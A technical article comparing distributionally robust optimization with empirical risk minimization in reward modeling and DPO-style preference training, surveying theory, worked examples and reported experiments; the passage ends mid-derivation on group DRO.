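# Distributionally robust training versus empirical risk minimization in reward modeling, preference learning and safety fine-tuning

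## Average-case and worst-case training on preference data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for conditions that may differ from those in its training data. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the model's average loss over the examples in a dataset. DRO minimizes the average loss on whichever dataset in a chosen family makes that loss highest. The idea comes from operations research, where Herbert Scarf used it in 1958 to decide how much a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places Scarf's study at the start of the field. Over the past few years, researchers have applied DRO to preference data, the judgments of better and worse that developers use to train language models to be helpful and safe.

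### From a comparison to a loss

A labeler, human or AI, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. If the question is whether two medicines are safe together, one response might name the interaction and suggest calling a pharmacist, while the other just says yes. The labeler's choice is a single training example. Early projects collected more information per prompt by showing labelers more responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had people pick the best of four, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, had them rank four to nine, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

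To turn choices into scores, almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers one response to another equal to its share of their combined strength. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, shows what happens on writing each strength as the exponential of a score $r$:

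$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ the logistic function. The probability depends only on the margin $m$, the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. The judge has a 50% chance of picking $y^+$ when the margin is 0 and an 88% chance when it is 2.

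Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood gives the logistic loss on each comparison:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The loss is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

### Two stages, or one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this loss to work in two stages, after an initial round of training on example answers. First comes the reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers train it on the comparisons with the loss above. In the second stage the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize

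$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The second term penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can start producing responses unlike any the reward model was trained on, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

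RLHF is now one of several methods for training a model after pretraining. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says preference training is used where quality is hard to specify.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) collapses the two stages into one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the second-stage objective: for any reward $r$, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

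$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rejected response's reward from the preferred one's. What remains is a margin that anyone can calculate from the model's own probabilities:

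$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

DPO uses this margin in the same logistic loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without sampling during training. The policy serves as an implicit reward model, so no separate one is needed. Because both methods minimize a logistic loss on a margin, the same robust modification applies to both.

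### The average and the worst case

Write $z$ for one comparison and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The two ways of training are then

$$\text{ERM:}\;\; \min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{DRO:}\;\; \min_\theta \; \max_{Q \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(\rho)} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(\rho)$, often called the "ambiguity set", usually contains every distribution $Q$ within a radius $\rho$ of the empirical distribution of the training data. At $\rho = 0$ the set contains only the empirical distribution, and DRO reduces to ERM.

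One can read the right-hand formula as a game in which a learner picks the model and an imaginary adversary then picks the data on which that model does worst. The learner has to choose with that reply in mind. Kuhn and colleagues call the adversary's half "nature's subproblem". They consider the older method, robust optimization, overly conservative for many practical uses because it lets the adversary pick the single worst outcome. In DRO, the adversary must instead pick a whole distribution from within the set.

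The ranking of two models can depend on the radius, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 90% of the comparisons concern common requests and 10% concern rare ones, and the adversary may shift up to a fraction $\rho$ of the total weight from common requests to rare ones.

| | Loss on common requests | Loss on rare requests | Average (ERM) | Worst case, ρ = 0.05 | Worst case, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
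| Model A | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

ERM selects model A, as does DRO with the smaller radius. At $\rho = 0.10$, DRO selects model B, which is twice as bad on the requests that make up most of the data. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the rare requests will become more common, which cannot be determined from the training data.

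Robust methods differ mainly in what the adversary can change. In group DRO, the adversary chooses the proportions of known groups of examples. In f-divergence DRO, it changes the weights of individual examples, within a limit on the total change. In Wasserstein DRO, it alters the examples themselves, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved.

Reweighting a dataset cannot produce a prompt that the dataset lacks. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes the related argument that the uncertainty sets of several f-divergences, including KL, leave out too many relevant distributions. In its numerical tests, the Wasserstein sets gave more realistic worst cases.

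### Four ways the data can shift

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) split a preference dataset into three parts that can change separately: the group a comparison comes from, the prompt, and which of the two responses the judge prefers. They hold the response pairs fixed, as an offline dataset does. Letting the pairs vary adds a fourth kind of shift.

The mix of users can change, as when a company collects comparisons mostly from one country and then launches in five others. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest case, where a majority group prefers one response, a minority group prefers the other, and average-case training favors the majority's choice. They propose applying group DRO across user groups, but acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group may be too conservative and may reduce average performance.

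Prompts can change after training, as when a model trained on English questions gets the same questions in another language. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recounts an experiment in which translating the prompts lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.29%. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered accuracy more, to 65.69%.

The preferences can change, or the labels can be wrong from the start. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists differences between annotators, selection bias and drift over time as reasons why preferences in use may not match those in training. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a training population that mostly favors one completion and a user population that favors the other.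 If the model cannot tell the two populations apart, and the uncertainty set covers both in full, the only robust solution under the logistic loss is a margin of zero, which leaves the model indifferent between the completions. Mislabeling produces a similar mismatch, but the error is in the training data, as when a tired labeler clicks the wrong button, and the preferences in deployment are fine.

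Finally, the policy's responses can drift away from the ones that people compared. A summarization model might start with summaries much like those the labelers saw and, after many updates, write longer and more emphatic ones that no labeler judged. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes over-optimization to this shift. In over-optimization, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The paper's analysis assumes that the reward model cannot represent human judgment exactly, so training can only find the best approximation for the starting policy's responses. That approximation is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses, and even unlimited comparisons of the old responses would not fix this.

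This last shift differs from the others because its direction is known. The developer has both policies, so Ackermann and colleagues can compute how much more likely the current policy is to produce each old pair and reweight the reward model's training data accordingly. Preferences that drift with time are a similar case. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports work in which giving exponentially less weight to old comparisons kept the accumulated shortfall in performance within a bound, while standard DPO got worse. Both methods use weighted averages and no adversary. Worst-case training makes most sense when a developer expects a shift but doesn't know its direction.

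Factors other than the loss also affect how much a given shift lowers accuracy. In the RewardMATH results of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), an explicit reward model and a DPO-style implicit one had similar accuracy on familiar data, at 97.9% and 97.2%. Under token-level changes, the explicit model's accuracy fell to 91.8% and the implicit model's to 51.5%, which is close to chance. In a different domain, both were close to chance (56.3% and 51.7%). Few robust losses have an effect as large as the 40-point gap under token-level changes, so comparing a robust DPO model with an ordinary reward model provides little evidence about robustness.

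### What it means for a robust loss to beat ERM

The question is whether minimizing the worst-case loss produces a better model than minimizing the average loss, given the same preference dataset, one named distribution shift, and equally careful tuning of both methods. Papers measure "better" in at least three ways.

One measure is the worst-case loss. DRO should do better on it almost by construction, since this is the quantity it minimizes, but it can still do worse if the optimizer fails or the gain does not carry over to fresh data. A better result shows that the training worked, but not that the deployment data lie in the uncertainty set.

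Accuracy on a specified shifted test is more informative. Jian and Yang compared ordinary DPO with WDPO, Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein version, on a benchmark built from an emotion dataset. They report accuracy over all comparisons and accuracy on the worst of six groups found by clustering.

| Model and test | DPO, average / worst group | WDPO, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, no shift | 86.87 / 77.78 | 84.87 / 84.13 |
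| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, combined shift | 82.60 / 76.40 | 84.21 / 78.76 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, no shift | 88.75 / 86.19 | 87.53 / 84.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, combined shift | 87.44 / 82.61 | 86.71 / 81.16 |

On the Qwen model without a shift, WDPO scores 2 points lower than ordinary DPO on average but more than 6 points higher for the worst group, which is the desired trade-off. With group, prompt and preference shifts applied together, WDPO scores higher on both measures. On the LLaMA model, ordinary DPO does better in all four comparisons. An honest evaluation of only one of these two small models could therefore have favored either method.

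Average accuracy can hide opposite changes in different categories. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained reward models on a 2-billion-parameter base with an f-divergence method. At their best setting, $\rho = 0.2$, average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 72.3% to 72.9%, a small gain given standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5 points. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on the hard chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%.

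The third measure is the quality of the final policy, which is what users interact with. Mandal and colleagues trained policies using their robust reward models and a robust version of the reinforcement learning step. At a radius of $\rho = 0.2$, where the reward model had looked best, the policy scored slightly below the standard one on all three test sets, by margins within the noise. The policy trained at $\rho = 0.1$ did better, with gains of 1.2 and 1.7 points on the two sets that differed from the training data.

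*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a more accurate reward model may not be better for training a policy. Accuracy depends only on the order in which the model ranks responses, while reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be well separated. The paper proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so cutting that variance to a thousandth raises the bound tenfold. A policy can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one. This matters for robust losses because many of them restrain large margins. Shrinking every score by the same factor is harmless, since developers commonly normalize rewards. But squeezing together the scores of the responses that the policy is likely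 to produce would slow training, and accuracy figures would not show it.

How far developers can trust accuracy also depends on how they will use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicts results in best-of-N sampling, where the system generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. For RLHF, it found that results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model. A robust reward model with better benchmark accuracy is therefore probably the better choice for best-of-N, but the case for using it in RLHF is much weaker until someone has trained a policy with it and tested the result.

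## When a robust loss and an ordinary loss produce the same model

A developer can replace the ordinary loss with a robust one, tune it carefully, and end up with essentially the same model. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that f-divergence DRO ranks models by accuracy in the same order as ERM. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that when a model can fit every training example, reweighting the examples changes the path of training but not the final model. Both results rest on assumptions that preference training meets only in part, which limits how far they apply to it.

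### Worst-case accuracy is just accuracy

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. A reward model gets a comparison wrong when the margin is negative, and its error rate is one minus the pairwise accuracy that benchmarks report.

In f-divergence DRO, the adversary reweights the examples by factors that must average 1, and the radius limits how far the factors can diverge from 1. Under the 0-1 loss, every mistake has the same loss, so the adversary can maximize the total by giving all the mistakes one large factor and all the correct answers one small one. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the error rate and the radius. Hu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error rises strictly with the error rate until it reaches 1, and that all models with higher error rates tie at 1.

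Total variation makes the arithmetic easy. Here ρ is the share of the total weight that the adversary can move, and the adversary moves all of it from correct answers to mistakes. For a model with error rate $e > 0$:

$$\text{worst-case error} = \min(1,\; e + \rho)$$

At ρ = 0.2, error rates of 0.10 and 0.12 become worst-case rates of 0.30 and 0.32. A chi-squared limit of 0.5 instead raises the original rates to 0.31 and 0.35, which widens the gap but keeps the order. At ρ = 0.9, both worst-case rates reach 1, the same as for a model that is always wrong.

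This calculation ignores where the mistakes fall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test comparisons concern medicines, and two reward models make these errors:

| | Errors on 100 medical comparisons | Errors on 900 others | Error rate | Worst case, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 12 | 108 | 12% | 32% |

Anyone worried about medical questions would want model B, but f-divergence DRO picks model A, as ERM does. In the earlier example of common and rare requests, DRO could pick a different model from ERM because the adversary had to move weight between whole groups. Hu and colleagues propose the same restriction as a remedy. The developer names the groups whose proportions might change, and the adversary must reweight all examples within a group by the same factor.

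The theorem also applies to model selection. A developer who picks a checkpoint or a regularization strength by its worst-case error within an f-divergence set will make the same choice as one who uses plain accuracy, unless the worst-case error reaches 1.

### The same answers with smaller margins

Developers train on a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, such as the logistic loss, because the 0-1 loss has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Hu and colleagues show that even with such a substitute, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, f-divergence DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For preference data, that classifier picks the response that most judges prefer.

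Robust training does change the margins. If 70% of judges prefer the first response in a comparison, ERM sets the margin to log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. An adversary that can move 10% of the weight (ρ = 0.1) cuts the majority to 60%, which lowers the robust margin to log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At ρ = 0.2 the split is even and the margin is zero, which is the indifferent solution that Xu and colleagues describe. As ρ grows, the robust model favors the same response by a smaller margin until the margin reaches zero, but it never switches to the other response.

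Real models have limited data and can't represent every function. For this case, Hu and colleagues show that DRO amounts to ERM with a steeper loss. The adversary never needs to give a higher-loss example less weight than a lower-loss one. If it did, swapping the two weights would raise the total loss without breaking the limit. The weight is therefore a non-decreasing function $h$ of the loss, and any stationary point of DRO (a point where the gradient vanishes) is also a stationary point of ERM on a new loss with slope

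$$\ell_{\text{steep}}'(m) = h(\ell(m))\, \ell'(m)$$

This holds for deep networks as well as linear models. The function $h$ depends on the final losses, so a developer can't usually write the new loss down in advance. But KL divergence gives a recognizable case. The adversary's weights are then proportional to $e^{\ell/\gamma}$, where the temperature $\gamma$ depends on the radius. At $\gamma = 1$ the weight on a comparison with logistic loss is proportional to $1+e^{-m}$. Multiplying by the logistic slope, $-1/(1+e^{m})$, leaves $-e^{-m}$, which is the slope of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. The size of the slope is how hard a comparison pulls on the model:

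| Margin | Pull under the logistic loss | Pull under the exponential loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 7.39 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 148 |

A comparison with a large negative margin may be a rare case that the model has failed to learn or an easy case with the wrong label, and the adversary cannot distinguish the two. For a mislabeled comparison at a margin of −5, the gradient with respect to the margin is about twice as large as at a margin of 0 under the logistic loss, and 148 times as large under the exponential loss.

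Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers, not language models, on eight datasets. f-divergence DRO made more errors than ERM on all eight, though the gap was tiny on one (15.4% against 15.3%) and much larger on another (30.8% against 25.2%). Under the worst shift in class proportions, f-divergence DRO beat ERM on two datasets, tied on one and lost on five. A version that gave every example in a class the same weight did much better. On a letter-recognition dataset, it cut the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5%, while ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. Plain f-divergence DRO did achieve the lowest worst-case value of the loss it trained on, but this usually didn't reduce errors, so failed optimization doesn't explain its poor results.

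### When margins matter more than accuracy

These results suggest that f-divergence DRO has little to offer a reward model that only has to choose between two responses. With a limited model, training with the two losses can still lead to different choices on individual comparisons, as the shifts between categories in Mandal and colleagues' results suggest. But the theory doesn't imply that the robust model will be right more often on shifted data when the choices differ.

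Policy training also depends on reward variance, which equals half the average squared margin between two responses drawn independently from the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can separate one policy's likely responses well and another's poorly. Checking whether robust training has compressed the scores too much therefore requires responses from the policy that will be trained.

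In DPO, a change in the margin is a change in the policy itself. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out what perfect training would produce if a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y^+$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

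With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 70% majority, ordinary DPO multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 4,800. The robust version from the example above, which treats the majority as 60%, multiplies them by 58. With long responses, the reference policy can easily be 1,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. In that case, ordinary DPO favors the preferred response by nearly 5 to 1, while robust DPO still favors the rejected one by 17 to 1.

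Both policies give the preferred response the higher implicit reward, so they have the same pairwise accuracy, and Hu and colleagues' result about predictions holds. But a user would see different behavior. Chen and colleagues distinguish reward accuracy, which compares the implicit rewards, from ranking accuracy, which compares the probabilities with which the policy writes each response. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users get samples from the policy.

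In this example, robust DPO stays closer to the reference policy than ordinary DPO does, but raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.21 in ordinary DPO gives the same policy on this comparison. The methods differ on other comparisons, because the adversary cuts a 70% majority's margin by about half and a 90% majority's by about a third, while a higher $\beta$ shrinks every change in the log-odds by the same factor. If a paper reports a gain for robust DPO without tuning $\beta$ in the baseline, the gain may come entirely from staying closer to the reference policy.

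### Reweighting changes the path but not the end point

Zhai and colleagues study where training ends up if it runs for long enough. They consider every method that gives each training example a weight and updates the model on the weighted average loss, even if the weights change at every step. This class includes group DRO, f-divergence DRO and importance weighting, which uses fixed weights to correct a known imbalance. It does not include Wasserstein DRO when the adversary alters the examples.

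Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Let the model predict $\langle \theta, x \rangle$, and let it have more parameters than there are training examples. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and weights $q_i$ is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \left(\langle \theta^{(t)}, x_i \rangle - y_i\right) x_i$$

Each training step changes $\theta$ by a linear combination of the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The example weights affect only the coefficients, so the total change in $\theta$ always stays in the span of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, this span has n dimensions. Fitting all the labels exactly imposes n equations on n unknowns, so exactly one point in the span fits them all. ERM and any weighting scheme that drives the training loss to zero must therefore end at that point.

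Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. The first input is (1, 0, 0) with label 2, and the second is (0, 1, 0) with label −1. Training ends at (2, −1, 0) whether the second example gets 1% of the weight or 99%, though extra weight makes the model fit that example sooner. The third parameter never moves, so the example weights have no effect on how the model treats inputs unlike the two it has seen.

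Zhai and colleagues checked the argument on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss, and the differences between the resulting models' parameters shrank to zero.

Very wide neural networks behave almost linearly near their initial parameters, so a linear model whose features are the network's initial gradients approximates them throughout training. For fully connected networks with squared loss, the paper proves that the gap between reweighted and ordinary predictions at any test point shrinks toward zero as the width grows. The proof assumes that the learning rate is small and that each example's weight converges to a positive value.

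Classification with the logistic loss, the case closest to preference learning, works differently because the loss never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, its parameters keep growing without limit, but Zhai and colleagues prove that their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin over the training set is as large as possible for parameters of a given length. That definition doesn't involve the example weights, so reweighting and ERM again lead to the same classifier.

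This convergence can be extremely slow. In the experiment on the six images, the logistic version ran for 10 million epochs (passes through the data) before the losses became too small for the computer to represent and training stalled. A small gap between the methods still remained. The paper's unregularized logistic result also does not cover wide neural networks, because the linear approximation breaks down as the parameters grow.

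Regularization can make a robust loss and ERM produce different models, but only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues add a penalty on the squared distance from the initial parameters. For wide networks with squared loss, they prove that if the training loss still falls below some small $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the six-image test, a penalty of 0.1 left all three methods at the same point, while a penalty of 10 kept the training loss above zero and led them to different points. This fits an earlier finding by Sagawa and colleagues that group DRO needed strong regularization to help the worst-off group.

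### How far preference training actually goes

Reward model training usually stops long before such limits. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley-Terry models for one epoch because they are known to overfit after that. *RewardBench 2* calls one epoch common practice but notes strong results with two or more. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) uses one epoch when training all the parameters and two when training low-rank adapters (small sets of added parameters). *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses three epochs on data with 25% label noise.

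Training for one epoch is a special case because the model sees each comparison only once, so it can't have memorized the comparison before computing its loss. A high loss then reflects real difficulty or a bad label, which gives the adversary meaningful differences in loss on which to base its weights. By the third epoch, a large model may have memorized most of the answers.

Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO for five epochs. At the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Part of the reason is that a positive DPO margin isn't enough to reverse a ranking. If the reference policy gives the wrong response 1,000 times the probability of the right one and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 to about 0.41 before the ranking reverses. An uncorrected pair may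 therefore have a lower loss than it started with, but the model was clearly far from fitting all its training data.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) comes closest to testing the theory on current language models. It shows that under the same kind of linear approximation, DPO becomes logistic regression with one feature vector per comparison. If some change to the parameters can make every margin positive, the direction of the parameter change during training converges to the max-margin solution. Combined with Zhai and colleagues' linear result, this implies that reweighted DPO would eventually converge to the same direction, provided the feature vectors are linearly independent and every weight settles above zero.

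To see how close real training comes, Sasaki and Sato tracked how much each pair pulled on the model over the whole run. DPO scales each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, which starts at one half and fades as the pair's margin grows. If all pairs contributed equally, the top tenth would hold 10% of the accumulated weight:

| Model | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
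| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 11.2% | 39.9% | 43.8% |

After one epoch, the pairs had contributed almost equally, so training was far from the limit and different weights could still have produced a different model. By the second epoch, ordinary DPO was already concentrating on the hard pairs, which is much of what a robust loss would do. These figures come from only 1,000 pairs, and the experiment included no reweighted runs. The linear approximation may also fail during long training.

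Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that weights can affect what a model learns early in training even when they don't change the final result. They trained a small image classifier on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40 but didn't separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, the classifier had improved on both common and rare digits by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods reach the same solution, but ordinary training learns the distinction between common classes faster by a factor of the square root of the imbalance, or about three when the imbalance is ten to one. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which the effect of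 weights also faded as training went on.

A robust loss can therefore look better after one epoch only because it learns the rare cases sooner. Comparing both methods at several checkpoints would show whether ordinary training catches up before it overfits. Early stopping does not guarantee a gain. Zhai and colleagues say it can help on easy tasks, but they cite two large benchmark studies in which robust methods mostly failed to beat ERM even with early stopping.

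### Other gaps between theory and practice

The proofs use gradient descent, but developers typically use Adam or a variant, which rescales each parameter's update separately. That rescaling can take the update outside the span of the inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam converges to a different max-margin classifier, for which the size of the parameters is measured by their largest absolute value. The definition of this classifier doesn't include the example weights either, so switching to Adam changes the final model but doesn't obviously make it depend on the weights.

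**Number of trainable parameters.** Low-rank adapters can still have millions of parameters for tens of thousands of comparisons, enough in principle to fit them all. If only a reward model's last layer is trained, its 4,096 parameters, for example, will generally not fit 60,000 comparisons perfectly, so the loss weights determine which comparisons it fits more closely. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies last-layer retraining for this reason, and cites earlier evidence that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

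**KL penalties** look like the regularization in Zhai and colleagues' theorem but mostly don't play that role. In RLHF, the penalty applies while the policy trains and doesn't stop the reward model from fitting its labels. In DPO, $\beta$ is part of the loss, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. Chen and colleagues point out that if raters are truly unanimous, the optimal ratio of probabilities is infinite.

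Contradictory labels are the clearest case where weights matter no matter how long training continues. If seven people prefer one response and three prefer the other, no model can fit all ten labels, and the best margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the total weights on each side. With equal weights it is log(7/3), or 0.85. Doubling the weight of the minority lowers it to log(7/6), or 0.15, and tripling it reverses the preference. However, most public datasets have a single rater for each comparison or, as Chen and colleagues note, record only the aggregated preference. Reducing a 7–3 split to one label hides the disagreement, and a large model can fit that label perfectly. A developer who expects users to disagree should therefore keep the individual votes.

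Weighting the training data can also change the result of ordinary fine-tuning. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, giving more weight to easy examples, whereas DRO gives more weight to hard ones. Weighting individual tokens made it hard for the model to learn the new task, and weighting whole sequences worked significantly better. The weights that help may therefore differ from those DRO would choose.

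A developer can tell which situation applies by measuring the unweighted training loss at the checkpoint they would deploy, which takes little compute. If many comparisons still have a substantial loss, the choice of weights can matter. If nearly all the losses are close to zero, reweighting probably won't change much, and the developer needs a method that changes which model training converges to. Zhai and colleagues suggest more data, a better starting model, or a different loss. One such loss divides the margins of rare cases by a constant, so the model has to separate them more widely. Multiplying the loss on those cases by a constant is another form of reweighting.

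## Training for the worst-off group

Preference data often include information that can be used to group examples, such as the labeler's country or team, or the topic of the prompt. Developers can then use group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. Because the adversary must give every example in a group the same weight, group DRO can select a different model from ERM even when accuracy is the only measure. Whether that model is better depends on why a group has a high loss. Its members may want different answers from everyone else, or their examples may just be rare or hard to learn.

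### The objective and the weight update

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$, with $K$ groups in all. Group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\, L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q}\, \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on one group. There is no radius to choose. The uncertainty set already includes a deployment in which every user belongs to the worst-off group.

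The obvious way to train is to find the worst group at each step and update on that group alone. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found an algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs changes the weights gradually. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group $g$ and an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$ on that example.
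2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the new $q_g$.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.39 and 1.20. If we set $\eta = 0.5$ and, for simplicity, update both groups at once, the weights grow by factors of 1.22 and 1.82. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.40 and 0.60. The factors compound over training, so a group that has had a high loss for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after its loss comes down. Sagawa and colleagues measured less than a 5% difference in running time between this method and ordinary training.

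For convex losses, they prove that the worst-group loss approaches its best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) handles the case where the number of samples available varies from step to step, for example because human reviewers have limited time. With $K$ groups, its method needs on the order of $K \log K / \epsilon^2$ samples to reach an error of $\epsilon$, which is near-optimal. Going from 5 groups to 50 multiplies the number of samples needed by about 24. Language model losses are not convex, so neither guarantee covers them, but this growth is a reason not to divide the data into too many groups.

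### Groups that want different answers

For example, two groups might compare the same two responses to a single prompt. Group A supplies 80% of the data and prefers response 1 with probability 0.9. Group B supplies the other 20% and prefers it with probability 0.2. The reward model's input doesn't include the group, so its margin between the two responses has to be the same for both groups.

ERM fits the pooled data, so it predicts that a judge will prefer response 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. This is close to group A's rate of 0.9 but far from group B's rate of 0.2. Group DRO predicts 0.5.

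| Training | Predicted probability | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.76 | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ERM, model told the group | 0.90 for A, 0.20 for B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The 0.5 does not depend on the 80/20 split. If a share $a_g$ of group $g$ prefers response 1, the group's expected logistic loss at margin $m$ simplifies to

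$$L_g(m) = \log(1+e^{m}) - a_g m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_A(m) - L_B(m) = -(a_A - a_B)\,m$$

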